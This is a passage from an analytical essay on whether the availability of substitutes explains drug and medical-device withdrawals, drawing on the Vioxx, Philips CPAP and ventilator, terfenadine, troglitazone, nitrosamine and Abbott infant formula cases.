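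The claims study's result for hospital admissions and endoscopies is less reassuring than it looks, because the study could not have detected an increase of the size the pooled trials imply. In those trials, older NSAIDs caused about 8 extra perforations, ulcers and bleeds a year per 1,000 users, or roughly 0.7 a month. The claims study's margin of error ran from 3.0 fewer events a month to 3.5 more.

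Much less is known about pain, which claims data do not measure. At the FDA's hearings in February 2005, many patients said that coxibs were the only drugs that controlled their pain (*Open Public Hearing*, 2005). People who speak at a hearing are not a random sample of users, and Jenkins and Seligman noted that no controlled trial had tested whether patients who do badly on one NSAID do better on another. But they accepted that doctors widely believe this happens, and treated that belief as one reason to keep a range of these drugs on sale.

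The evidence suggests that the withdrawal did little harm to the typical user but considerable harm to some. Premise 2 holds as a claim about averages.

### A fault in common

In the months after the withdrawal, new trial results raised doubts about the substitutes. In another trial on bowel polyps, patients on Celebrex had 2.5 or 3.4 times the placebo group's risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes, depending on the dose. A nearly identical trial found almost no increase. Bextra roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery.

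Collins and colleagues estimated from Medicaid data that, up to March 2005, the withdrawal of Vioxx cut prescriptions for Bextra by 52% and raised those for Celebrex by about 16%. Prescribing of the remaining coxibs also rose for a time in Scotland and Germany. But Celebrex's gains did not last. In England, pharmacies dispensed more than 2.5 million Celebrex prescriptions in 2004 and only about 800,000 in 2005, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*.

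Merck also changed its view of the class. Kim told the advisers in February 2005 that Vioxx was no longer "unique in its cardiovascular risk", and that the company would have to consider what this meant if the FDA decided that the benefits of coxibs outweighed the risks for some patients. This applies premise 1 in reverse. If the alternatives were as dangerous as Vioxx, they were no longer much of a reason to keep it off the market.

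The 32 advisers then voted on whether each drug's benefits justified selling it. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* gives the results as 31–1 for Celebrex, 17–13 for Bextra with two abstentions, and 17–15 for letting Vioxx return. Ten of the advisers had past financial ties to drug companies, and nine of them voted for Vioxx. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14–8 against letting it return.

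Healio's *Merck stands by rofecoxib recall action* (2005) reported that Merck still had no plans to bring the drug back. To do so, Merck would have had to submit a new application to the FDA and revise the label, and Jenkins and Seligman wanted another advisory meeting first. Vioxx therefore stayed off the market even after one of Merck's two reasons for withdrawing it had become much weaker.

In their memo of 6 April 2005, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that until better data arrived, the FDA should treat the heart risk as common to all NSAIDs, old and new, except aspirin. They could not rank the three coxibs by risk, and they warned that moving from a coxib to an older NSAID might not reduce the danger. Landers (2005) reported in *FDA ponders future for Cox-2 drugs* that several advisers shared this worry and feared patients would rush to older drugs that nobody had studied as carefully.

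Because the drugs shared the heart risk, it was harder to justify withdrawing any one of them. Jenkins and Seligman wrote in their memo that this risk alone would not have been enough to remove Bextra, because they had no evidence that it was higher than with other NSAIDs. But Bextra also caused rare skin reactions. The FDA had received reports of seven deaths from them, and nobody could predict which patients were in danger. No study had shown that Bextra had an advantage over other NSAIDs, and Jenkins and Seligman argued that keeping it was less valuable because more than 20 NSAIDs were on the market. Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request the day after the memo.

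The same memo supported keeping Toradol, another NSAID with a serious warning on its label. Toradol was the only NSAID available by injection for pain, so patients who could not swallow pills had no equivalent. This is the best evidence in the Vioxx affair that substitutes can change a decision, because the same officials counted the availability of alternatives against Bextra and the lack of them in Toradol's favour. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors can limit Toradol's risks by stopping it after five days and had no such way to manage Bextra's.

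Later trials were more favorable to Celebrex. SCOT, a trial of more than 7,000 patients, found it as safe as other NSAIDs, according to the University of Dundee's *Study shows celecoxib as safe as other prescribed NSAIDs*. Michigan Public (2018) reported that an FDA panel affirmed its safety in 2018, after a study of more than 24,000 patients that the agency had ordered in 2005. SCOT suggests that many of the people who switched from Celebrex to an older NSAID in 2005 gained little safety. It does not show that Celebrex is harmless to the heart, because a comparison with older NSAIDs cannot reveal a risk that they all share.

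### The same alternatives in 2000

The main objection to using Vioxx to support the claim is that its users had nearly all the same alternatives four years earlier, when the first serious warning came. In the VIGOR trial, which ended in March 2000, more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but about twice the risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death. The risk of a heart attack alone was five times as high, according to Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 2004 hearing.

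The FDA had the findings by June 2000, and its advisers discussed them in February 2001. The label changed in April 2002. Vioxx stayed on sale for almost two and a half years after that.

Merck's researchers attributed the result instead to naproxen protecting the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was raising the risk or naproxen was lowering it. It also used a dose of 50 mg a day, twice the dose in APPROVe and more than the label recommended for long-term use. Merck could point to other studies in which Vioxx looked no worse than a placebo. Outside researchers raised concerns in 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that a 2002 analysis, which included unpublished data from VIGOR, found a statistically significant increase in serious cardiovascular events.

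Merck also had an obvious financial incentive to prefer the naproxen explanation. Substitutes may even have strengthened that incentive, because anyone worried about Vioxx could ask for Celebrex instead. The Vindicator's *Merck recalls Vioxx; stock price plunges* reported that Vioxx sales had already fallen by 18% in the second quarter of 2004, partly over safety worries. Having many substitutes makes a withdrawal easier for users, but it can also mean that a company loses more sales if it admits a danger.

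People disagree about how far money influenced Merck. A Merck board member said that a company-funded report contained no evidence that senior managers had knowingly put patients at unacceptable risk. In the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a lawyer not involved in the litigation replied that nobody should be surprised when a company's own counsel reaches that conclusion.

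By September 2004 the alternatives to Vioxx had hardly changed, but the evidence about its risks had changed a great deal. Bextra was new, while Celebrex and the older NSAIDs were already available. APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference between the two groups to naproxen. Another recent study had found that patients on Vioxx were 50% more likely than patients on Celebrex to have a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, according to California Healthline's *Merck Announces Plans To Withdraw Arthritis Medication Vioxx From Market*.

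The Vioxx case is a serious problem for the view that good substitutes are sufficient for withdrawal. The drug stayed on sale for more than four years despite evidence of a grave danger and many available alternatives. The VIGOR trial had compared Vioxx directly with one of those alternatives, and patients taking the alternative had fewer heart attacks.

A defender can reply that the reading applies only once people recognise a danger, and that neither Merck nor the FDA fully recognised this one until the APPROVe trial. The defender can then keep the reading but must give up much of premise 4. If the alternatives stayed the same while the decision changed, they cannot explain why Merck acted in 2004 and not in 2000, but the new evidence can. Substitutes may still have played a smaller role by leading Merck, once the evidence was strong, to withdraw Vioxx instead of changing its label, which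 is roughly the explanation Merck gave in its letter.

Celebrex casts doubt even on that. By February 2005 the evidence against it was much like the evidence against Vioxx in September 2004. For each drug, one placebo trial showed at least double the risk and other long trials failed to confirm it. Celebrex users had nearly all the same alternatives, yet Pfizer kept selling the drug, and the FDA settled for a stronger warning and a new study. One possible reason is that in September 2004 people could still believe the alternatives were safer, and by the following spring they no longer could. That would fit the claim if what matters is how safe decision-makers believe the substitutes are, rather than how many there are. The other possibility is that the two companies made different choices on similar evidence, in which case having more than 20 alternatives did not decide the outcome for either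 of them.

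## Philips breathing machines: a recall with few alternatives

Vioxx and Celebrex were different drugs from different companies, so it is hard to say why one was withdrawn and the other stayed on the market. The Philips recall allows a closer comparison, because the same fault affected machines that treated sleep apnea and machines that kept people alive, and the two groups of users had different alternatives. If premise 3 is right that people resist, delay or soften a withdrawal when good substitutes are scarce, we would expect Philips and the regulators to have been more cautious about withdrawing the machines that kept people alive.

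### The machines and the foam

In obstructive sleep apnea, the airway collapses during sleep. A continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine holds it open by blowing a steady stream of air through a mask. A bilevel (BiPAP) machine does the same but uses higher pressure when the patient inhales than when they exhale. A ventilator assists or controls breathing, and some patients would die without one.

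Philips fitted all three with a polyurethane foam to make them quieter. The foam could crumble into particles that users might inhale or swallow, and it could give off chemicals. Philips (2021) announced the recall on 14 June 2021 and listed possible effects ranging from headaches to cancer, although only 0.03% of machines had drawn a complaint in 2020. That was about 1,300 complaints, according to Belkora, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. Eleven patients had symptoms that needed treatment, and none went to hospital.

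The FDA puts the number of recalled machines at 15 million, but Darroch (2026), in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, gives 5.5 million. If 1,300 complaints amounted to 0.03% of machines, Philips was counting roughly 4 million, so the FDA's figure probably includes many older machines that people had stopped using.

### Advice that kept changing

On the day of the announcement, Philips told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines and ask a doctor about other treatment. It told those who wanted to continue "due to lack of alternatives" to ask the doctor whether the benefit outweighed the risk. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop, because other ventilators "may not exist or may be severely limited". The FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021), a safety warning issued two weeks later,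 contains the same phrase.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), disagreed with Philips's instruction that people with sleep apnea stop using their machines before seeing a doctor. In *Philips recall action for CPAP, Bi-Level PAP devices and mechanical ventilators*, a series of dated updates, the TGA warned that stopping suddenly could harm people using sleep apnea machines or ventilators. Philips (2021) dropped the instruction in November.

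| Date in 2021 | Adviser | CPAP and BiPAP users | Ventilator users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Philips | Stop, and ask a doctor about other treatment | Do not stop or change treatment before talking to a doctor |
| 30 June | FDA | Decide with a doctor whether to stop, switch or continue | Do not stop or change treatment before talking to a doctor |
| 6 July | TGA | Do not stop without speaking to a doctor | Do not stop or alter treatment; make an appointment with a doctor |
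| 16 November | Philips | Ask a doctor about a suitable treatment plan | Continue treatment; see a doctor as soon as possible |

The advice on ventilators hardly changed, and the advice on sleep apnea machines became more like it. Philips said it was aligning itself with the FDA. Belkora and colleagues add that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, and medical societies had pressed for the change, arguing that untreated sleep apnea is also dangerous.

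On 10 September the FDA had also added CPAP and BiPAP machines to its list of devices in short supply. Philips softened its advice after alternatives had become visibly scarce, as one would expect from premise 3, but the doctors who asked for the change mainly cited the danger of stopping treatment.

On 18 June the TGA advised Australian pharmacies to take unsold machines off sale. Stopping sales did not take machines away from people who already had them, and the same notice told those in critical situations to keep using theirs until an alternative became available.

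### Why ventilators got different advice

The foam, the maker, the announcement date, the complaints on record and the FDA's legal powers were the same for both groups, so they cannot explain why Philips told one group to stop and the other to continue. Philips gave the scarcity of other ventilators as a reason. Unlike the explanation in Merck's letter, this one can be checked against a comparison group.

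The comparison cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of need, because ventilator patients had fewer alternatives and also far more to lose by going without. Greater need alone can raise the share of users a substitute must reach to justify a withdrawal. In the earlier worked example, that share was more than 86%. If the product's benefit rises from 10 to 100 and the substitute's from 9 to 99, with everything else unchanged, keeping the product is worth 96 per user and the substitute 97, so the substitute has to reach about 99% of users. Philips would therefore have had good reason to be more cautious about ventilators even if both groups had had equal access to alternatives.

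The advice given to sleep apnea patients supports the same conclusion. In its *Recommendations for Sleep and Critical Care Medicine Professionals Regarding Philips Recall Notice*, the American Thoracic Society told some CPAP and BiPAP users not to stop using their machines before seeing a doctor. These were people with severe breathing difficulties or serious heart, lung or nerve disease, people who had been very sleepy during the day before treatment, and people in jobs such as driving or flying. For everyone else, the society repeated Philips' advice to stop. All of these patients faced the same market for replacements, so the number of machines on sale cannot explain the difference in advice.

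An oral appliance or a change of sleeping position may be enough for people with mild apnea, so one could argue that they had better substitutes. That is fair under a broad definition of a substitute, but such a definition makes it nearly impossible to distinguish the scarcity of substitutes from the need for treatment, because someone who can manage without treatment for a few months will always seem to have an alternative.

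Nobody seems to have counted the available ventilators. "Severely limited" was a judgement, and supply soon changed. In December 2021 the TGA reported that Philips had resumed supplying the Trilogy Evo, a newer ventilator, to new patients in Australia, but still could not fill orders for new CPAP or BiPAP patients. By then, new ventilator patients there may have found it easier to get a Philips machine than new sleep apnea patients did.

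### A rival without enough parts

ResMed, the market leader, was the obvious alternative for sleep apnea patients. Philips was second in almost every country where it sold. The FDA had no evidence that other makers' machines had the fault. ResMed's machines did the same job and doctors already prescribed them, but the company lacked spare capacity.

ResMed's chief executive, Mick Farrell, told investors on 5 August 2021 that the company had been "forced to allocate products" and would not be able to fill the whole gap left by the Philips recall (Refinitiv, *Q4 2021 Resmed Inc Earnings Call*, 2021). He said the factories had spare capacity but not enough parts, because electronic components were scarce worldwide and ResMed was competing for them with makers of phones and cars.

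Things had improved only somewhat by the next call, in October. In Refinitiv's *Q1 2022 Resmed Inc Earnings Call* (2021), Farrell describes pleading for components with a company six steps up the supply chain. ResMed sold $494 million worth of devices that quarter and attributed $80 million to $90 million of it to the recall. By that estimate, the recall had raised its device sales by about a fifth, far too little to replace the second-largest maker. In January ResMed (2022) expected the extra demand to last at least twelve more months. MedTech Dive reported that a chip shortage was still limiting the company in August.

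Philips's machines were harder to replace than Vioxx partly because of the kind of product. Patients who stopped taking Vioxx needed only a month's supply of another painkiller at a time, while those who gave up a CPAP machine needed a whole new one at once. Philips advised replacing its machines after five years, so even excluding older ones, up to five years' worth of sales needed replacing at the same time, and no manufacturer keeps that much spare capacity.

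ResMed also put life-support ventilators first and, among sleep apnea patients, concentrated on the newly diagnosed. Farrell said that replacing recalled machines was Philips' job. Philips was putting its own output into replacements, so the two companies in effect divided the market. This was probably sensible, but many owners of recalled machines had to wait for Philips to replace them.

Patients who found another machine could still face switching costs. A doctor wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that many had paid $500 or more themselves. US insurers normally expected a machine to last five years and could end coverage for patients who did not use theirs enough during a 90-day period. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) asked Medicare's administrators to relax both rules. Some machines were also harder to replace. According to *Switch of Nocturnal Non-Invasive Positive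 Pressure Ventilation (NPPV) in Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, simple CPAP and BiPAP machines were easy to swap, but doctors generally don't consider auto-BiPAP machines, which adjust their own pressure, interchangeable.

The VHA had 725,145 patients with recalled machines and expected machines from all makers to be scarce for one to two years. Its ethics centre considered first come, first served and a lottery before recommending that scarce machines go to those with the greatest clinical need. Priority went to patients with symptoms the foam might have caused, visible particles in the machine, a machine more than five years old, or a history of cleaning it with ozone or ultraviolet light, which could make the foam break down faster. Even these patients got another maker's machine only if the VHA had one. The others could either keep using the recalled machine until Philips replaced it or try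 a different treatment.

### Who stopped and who carried on

Most patients seem to have kept using the recalled machines. For *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea* (2023), Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 sleep clinicians between June and November 2022. The clinicians reported that 59.9% of their patients had continued with the recalled machine, 26.5% had stopped treatment, and more than a third were still waiting for a replacement. Among the clinicians, 62.4% had recommended that patients continue and 9.3% had encouraged them to stop.

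These are clinicians' estimates, and patients who gave up treatment may also have stopped seeing their doctors. Austin Health, an Australian hospital, had better data because it could compare hours of use before and after the recall. O'Rourke (2026) reports in *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* that average use among 368 patients fell from 5.56 to 4.23 hours a night in the six months after the regulator's notice. About three quarters of the patients used their machines less, but only 6.1% of those stopped completely, or about 17 people (5% of the whole group).

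Use might have fallen somewhat without the recall, and the pandemic had made it harder to see a doctor. Still, the result suggests that the supply of substitutes does not by itself determine what users do. These patients were on a subsidised programme for people with little money, and none could afford to buy or hire another machine. The TGA had told them not to stop without advice, but most cut back, apparently because the news had frightened them. Similarly, after the Vioxx withdrawal, people gave up other coxibs that were still on sale.

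The people who cut back tended to have milder apnea, and those who increased their use tended to have more severe apnea, so need also mattered in patients' own decisions. The share who stopped was much lower than in the US survey. This may be partly because Philips had first told US patients to stop, but the two studies measured different things in different ways.

### Repairs that took years and brought new faults

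Philips said in September 2021 that it intended to finish repairs and replacements within about 12 months. In Australia it had corrected about 20% of registered machines by December and over 60% by the following July, and the TGA noted that many other countries were further behind. The TGA did not describe the work as nearing its end until January 2024.

Progress in the US was harder to follow. Philips reported a total of 2.46 million replacement devices and repair kits on its website. In April 2023 the FDA pointed out that this total included kits Philips had sent to its own repair centres, and that considerably fewer machines had reached patients. CPAP and BiPAP machines stayed on the FDA's shortage list until July 2023.

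Some of the repaired machines were dangerous in new ways. In November 2022 Philips told the FDA about two problems in repaired Trilogy 100 and 200 ventilators. The silicone foam that replaced the original could come loose and block the air inlet, so the patient got too little air. Philips had also found particles in the air path of some machines, which the FDA later identified as remains of the old foam. For someone who depends on a ventilator, a blocked inlet may be a more urgent threat than a chemical that might cause cancer years later. In 2023 the FDA announced that some repaired DreamStations, Philips' main line of sleep apnea machines, had wrong or duplicate serial numbers. These machines could run on another person's prescription or deliver no treatment.

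Philips built some units of the newer Trilogy Evo with the same type of foam as the recalled machines, although the design called for a different one. In January 2022 the FDA put those units in its most serious class of recall as well. A ventilator patient who switched to one of them in the spring of 2021, shortly before the main recall, would still have had the faulty type of foam.

### How harmful the foam was

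The AASM reported that by late July 2021 the FDA knew of more than 1,200 complaints and more than 100 injuries. Later reports to the FDA included deaths, but anyone can file such a report, and it does not establish that the foam caused the harm.

Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey (2025) note in *There Was Something in the Air* that later evidence shows no increase in cancers among users, but that few studies have looked at other conditions. They describe one patient whose interstitial lung disease, which damages the tissue around the air sacs, went away after the patient stopped using a recalled machine. That is a reason to look for more cases, but a single recovery cannot show how often the foam causes the disease, or even that it did so here.

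According to the TGA, Philips named dimethyl diazene as one of the compounds users might breathe in, and later corrected this to acetone.

The legal settlements don't establish whether the machines harmed users either, because companies settle for many reasons. Darroch reports that Philips settled a mass claim by users for €1.1 billion in 2024 without admitting liability for their health problems, and reached an agreement in principle with the US Justice Department in 2026 for €288 million.

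If the foam rarely caused serious harm, the original instruction to stop using the machines was probably a mistake for many sleep apnea patients. Treatment can reduce the risk of accidents, strokes and depression, and patients who stopped would have given up that protection to avoid a smaller danger. In the survey by Robbins and colleagues, 91.5% of clinicians said the recall had affected their patients' health and well-being, but the survey did not measure by how much.

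### Uncertain harm and slow repairs

So patients may have kept their machines simply because the danger looked small, and they might have done so even if ResMed had had plenty to sell. The VHA's standard notes for doctors did call the overall risk of continued use very low. But the VHA also wanted to give its highest-priority patients a different machine straight away, and stock decided whether it could. For other patients, the small risk and the shortage both mattered, because even a small risk is worth removing if a safe machine is in stock, but much less so if the patient has to go without treatment for a year.

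Another explanation is that Philips could repair the machines. This accounts well for the form of the recall, because Philips planned from the first day to replace the foam and nobody needed to consider removing the machines for good. Merck could not give patients a safer version of Vioxx. But the prospect of repair does not explain what patients did while they waited, since it did not treat them in the meantime. The repair programme even made the shortage worse, because it used machines that Philips would otherwise have sold to new patients.

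Much of the delay also came from administrative problems rather than a shortage of rival machines. In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify users properly, after finding its efforts inadequate. The AASM explained that by that August many patients had registered but could not get a replacement because they no longer had an equipment supplier to confirm their prescription. Faster paperwork would have shortened the wait even if ResMed had built no extra machines.

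The delay before the recall is even harder to blame on a lack of alternatives. Darroch reports that Philips had suppressed customers' complaints and warnings about the foam for five years before it acted. Patients could not have resisted a recall during that time because nobody had proposed one to them. At that stage, as with Vioxx between 2000 and 2004, the company's handling of the early evidence mattered more than the availability of substitutes.

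In April 2024 a US court issued a consent decree, agreed to by Philips, that restricted the production and sale of new sleep apnea machines at several of the company's plants, with limited exceptions, until it met certain requirements. CPAP and BiPAP machines had left the shortage list nine months earlier, and many doctors had already changed brands. In a survey four years after the recall, Roy found that 36% of prescribers had last changed their main brand three to five years before, three quarters of them because of the recall. The Justice Department had begun negotiating the decree in July 2022, when machines were still scarce, so the shortage did not stop officials from seeking restrictions. It may have delayed the restrictions until patients could do without new Philips machines, or the negotiations may simply have taken that long.

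## Whether the pattern holds across other products

Premise 4 is that substitutes matter more than evidence, law and money. The Vioxx and Philips cases can't settle whether this is true, because in both cases several of these factors changed or differed together. A better test needs either many products or cases that differ in their substitutes and little else.

### Do replaceable drugs leave sooner?

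Pink Sheet's *Medical Advances Get More Chances When Safety Issues Arise*, an article in the drug industry's trade press, offers some direct support. It reports that among drugs withdrawn from sale in the US, "me-too" drugs, which work much like something already on sale, left the market sooner after the first signs of danger than drugs that were first in their class or a clear advance on earlier treatment. The article concludes that the FDA gives me-too drugs little benefit of the doubt but goes to great lengths to keep medical advances available to at least some patients.

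The graded reading predicts this. But withdrawals are rare, so any such comparison covers few drugs. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted 22 withdrawals among the 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. When so few cases are split into groups, one slow withdrawal can change the result.

Canadian records allow a rough check. *How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada* covers 292 drugs, of which 98 were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way. Eleven of the 292 left the market for safety reasons, and five of these were first in class. Combining this classification with Lexchin's dates, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,844 days for those five and about 1,176 days for the other six.

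The order matches the trade-press finding, although these times are measured from approval rather than from the first sign of danger. The difference is not robust, however. One of the five first-in-class drugs, the sepsis treatment drotrecogin alfa, left the market because it failed to show a benefit, and without it the group's median drops to about 1,531 days. The individual times also overlap heavily, ranging from 408 to 3,571 days in one group and from 565 to 1,997 in the other.

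A study of withdrawn drugs is also biased because it omits the dangerous drugs that stayed on the market. Suppose 200 drugs turn out to be dangerous, and half of them are hard to replace. Regulators withdraw 50 of the replaceable drugs after an average of two years. They keep 95 of the hard-to-replace drugs under restrictions and withdraw the other five within months because those five are extremely dangerous. Someone who studied only the 55 withdrawals would conclude that hard-to-replace drugs are withdrawn sooner, and would miss that only 5% of them were withdrawn, compared with 50% of the replaceable drugs. In other circumstances, the same bias could exaggerate the effect of substitutes or make one appear where none exists.

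Reviews of withdrawals leave out most drugs with a recognised danger, because most are never withdrawn. The health-care news outlet AJMC reported on a study of 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. About 130 (23.2%) drew a safety warning or other safety action, but only about 8 (1.4%) were withdrawn for safety reasons. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, similarly argues that reviews of withdrawals mean little without information on approvals and warnings.

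The study of 292 Canadian drugs includes those that stayed on the market. Serious warnings or withdrawals affected 33 first-in-class drugs and 49 others. Five of the 33 (15%) and six of the 49 (12%) were withdrawn. If being easy to replace decided whether a drug was withdrawn, the share should be much higher among the others, which had more substitutes.

However, first-in-class status is a crude sign of scarcity. The psoriasis drug efalizumab was first in its class, but its users had plenty of other treatments. A better sign may be whether independent assessors considered a drug a major therapeutic advance, as they did for 25 of the 292. One of those 25 was withdrawn, compared with 10 of the other 267, so both rates are about 4%. The withdrawn advance was again drotrecogin alfa, which turned out not to work. With so few withdrawals, a moderate effect of substitutes could easily go unnoticed.

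None of the large reviews of withdrawals discussed here counted the alternatives to each drug. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, recorded each drug's harm, the evidence for it, the dates and the countries. In *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, a later study of 83 drugs, they assessed whether doctors could identify the patients at risk, monitor them, or prevent the harm, and whether the benefits outweighed it.

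Alternatives are among the recorded reasons for withdrawal. Bindel and Seifert have a category for drugs replaced by better treatments. The *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions* gives "Superseded by safer products" as one reason for withdrawing the antibacterial drug acetylfuratrizine. These entries show that alternatives sometimes mattered, but they don't show how often regulators kept a drug that had just as many alternatives.

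Of the 462 drugs in the review, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. As with the painkiller nimesulide, differences in the available alternatives seem unlikely to explain so much disagreement between countries. But Rawson points out that nobody knows how many of these drugs were ever sold elsewhere, so the figures may overstate the disagreement.

### When a better drug arrives

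Terfenadine is a clearer test, because its substitutes changed while the drug stayed the same. It went on sale in the US in 1985 as Seldane, a hay fever drug that didn't make people drowsy. The body normally turns it into fexofenadine, which relieves the symptoms. Some common antibiotics and antifungals block this conversion, so terfenadine can build up in the blood and disturb the heart's rhythm, occasionally killing the patient. The FDA gave the drug its strongest type of warning in 1992 but left it on sale.

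In July 1996 the FDA approved fexofenadine as a separate drug. In January 1997 it proposed to withdraw terfenadine, citing "the cardiac safety advantage of fexofenadine hydrochloride over terfenadine". *Per-Drug Case Files*, a collection of histories of withdrawn US drugs, quotes this and calls the case a "safer alternative" withdrawal. It dates the withdrawal to 1997 in one place and February 1998 in another. Both dates are defensible, because the maker announced its decision in December 1997 and stopped supplying the drug in February 1998.

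The maker's timing also fits the claim. It sold terfenadine both alone and combined with a decongestant, and it announced that it would discontinue both products within days of the FDA approving a version of fexofenadine with a decongestant.

But terfenadine already had a good substitute. Loratadine, another hay fever drug that rarely causes drowsiness, had been on the US market since 1993 and did not carry the same danger. Fexofenadine, however, is what terfenadine becomes in the body, so hardly anyone could argue that patients would lose a benefit by switching to it. This nearly perfect match seems to have mattered more than the availability of several good substitutes.

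Financial interest may also explain why the company cooperated. The company made both drugs, and terfenadine was old enough to face cheap generic copies. Withdrawing terfenadine moved customers to the company's newer drug. But this doesn't explain why the FDA made its proposal.

*Per-Drug Case Files* finds similar reasoning behind the withdrawal of mibefradil, a blood pressure drug. Its maker withdrew it in June 1998, less than a year after approval. At least 25 other drugs were unsafe to take with it, and one stated reason for the withdrawal was that it offered no special benefit over the alternatives.

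The diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin) is a harder case. It was the first US drug of a type that makes the body respond better to insulin, and it could destroy the liver. *Per-Drug Case Files* attributes about 63 deaths and seven liver transplants to it. The company selling it in Britain withdrew it on 1 December 1997, about two months after launch. In the US, the FDA instead changed the label to require more liver tests.

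Two drugs similar to troglitazone, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos), reached the US market in mid-1999. In March 2000 the FDA asked troglitazone's maker to withdraw it, explaining that the newer drugs offered the same benefits without the same risk. The delay of about eight months after the second drug arrived makes sense, since the FDA needed some experience with both before it could call them safer for the liver.

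Britain, however, had neither drug in 1997 and withdrew troglitazone anyway. Those who think substitutes were decisive could reply that few British patients had come to rely on troglitazone in its two months on the market, while hundreds of thousands of Americans were taking it. Older diabetes drugs were available in both countries. Canadian patients managed without troglitazone. Canada approved it in May 1997, but a price dispute kept it off the market, and Lexchin found no sales there.

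The two regulators may also have judged risk differently. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, found that Britain withdrew more than twice as many new drugs on safety grounds as the US between 1971 and 1992. From 1993 to 2004, US withdrawals rose sharply, but more of the drugs withdrawn in Britain also stayed on the US market. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* attributes this to a change in the FDA's culture that led officials to interpret warning signs more permissively.

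The history of troglitazone gives this some support. An FDA medical officer, John Gueriguian, raised concerns about the drug's effects on the liver in August 1996, before approval, and according to *Per-Drug Case Files* the agency's advisers were never shown his report. So the FDA's attitude probably explains much of why troglitazone stayed on the market in 1997, and the arrival of substitutes explains much of why it was withdrawn in 2000.

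### Allowing more of a hazard when supply is short

Contamination provides an unusually clear test, because the regulator sets a numerical limit before it knows which drugs will exceed it. Nitrosamines are chemicals, many of them likely to cause cancer, that can form while a drug is being made or stored. The FDA's usual limit is the amount that, if taken every day for 70 years, would cause no more than about one extra cancer in 100,000 people. When a drug exceeds that limit, the agency can insist on a recall or temporarily accept a higher level.

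| Drug and main use | Usual limit (billionths of a gram a day) | Temporary limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranitidine, for heartburn | 96 | None; removed in April 2020 | – |
| Varenicline, for giving up smoking | 37 | 185 (2021) | 5 |
| Losartan, for high blood pressure | 96 | 982 (2019) | 10 |
| Rifampin, for tuberculosis | 96 | 3,000 (2020) | 31 |

The FDA expressed the rifampin limits as concentrations, 0.16 parts per million normally and 5 parts per million temporarily. The table shows them as daily amounts for someone taking the common 600 mg dose.

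Ranitidine users could turn to famotidine or several other heartburn drugs in which FDA tests had not found the contaminant. Tuberculosis patients had much less choice, because rifampin is central to standard treatment and its close relative rifapentine had a similar nitrosamine problem. The FDA said it was accepting the higher nitrosamine level to avoid shortages and keep patients on treatment.

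As with ventilators and sleep apnea machines, the need for these drugs differs as much as their supply. Untreated tuberculosis can kill the patient and spread to others, while untreated heartburn is usually a nuisance. Tuberculosis treatment is also short, so the exception was less drastic than a limit about 31 times the usual one suggests. Six months of rifampin at the temporary limit would expose a patient to about 0.54 mg of the contaminant, compared with about 2.45 mg over 70 years at the usual limit.

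Whether the product can be fixed also matters. Ranitidine itself can break down into a nitrosamine, and the FDA found that the amount increased with time and heat, so tablets that passed the test before shipping could still fail it after being stored at home. Rifampin's makers, by contrast, could try to reduce the contaminant during manufacturing.

Losartan makes it easier to separate supply from need. It has several close relatives that do much the same job, and people often take it for years. But one of those relatives, valsartan, had been subject to nitrosamine recalls since mid-2018, and many of its users had to switch. Contamination in both drugs used up the spare capacity, and the FDA tolerated ten times the usual nitrosamine limit in losartan while makers produced cleaner supplies. High blood pressure had not become more dangerous, so the shortage best explains the exception, which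 was again meant to be temporary.

On 17 February 2022 Abbott recalled powdered infant formula from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there, after several babies who had consumed formula from the plant fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns. Abbott made roughly 40% of US formula, and its few large competitors couldn't make up the loss quickly. By May many shops had run out.

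The recall excluded formulas for babies with rare metabolic disorders, who cannot safely live on ordinary formula. At the end of April, the FDA also let Abbott release specialised formula it had been holding at the plant, case by case, to patients who urgently needed it. The agency reasoned that for these patients the benefit might outweigh the risk of infection. The plant and the bacterium were the same for everyone, so the different treatment came from the alternatives each group of babies had and how badly they needed the formula.

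The recall of ordinary formula is evidence against the strict claim that a product can be withdrawn only if it has substitutes. Abbott recalled the formula even though its rivals did not have enough to replace it, and the shortage changed the policy only afterwards. Perhaps neither Abbott nor the FDA foresaw the shortage. The evidence against the formula was also inconclusive, since genetic tests did not match bacteria from the plant to the two samples available from sick infants. The age of the victims may have mattered more. Onakpoya and colleagues found in their study of drug deaths that regulators were more likely to act very quickly when children had died.

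### Drugs that came back

Natalizumab (Tysabri) left the market in February 2005, three months after US approval, because it could allow a rare and often fatal brain infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). It returned in June 2006, after patients with multiple sclerosis told FDA advisers that other drugs had failed them and that they were willing to take the risk.

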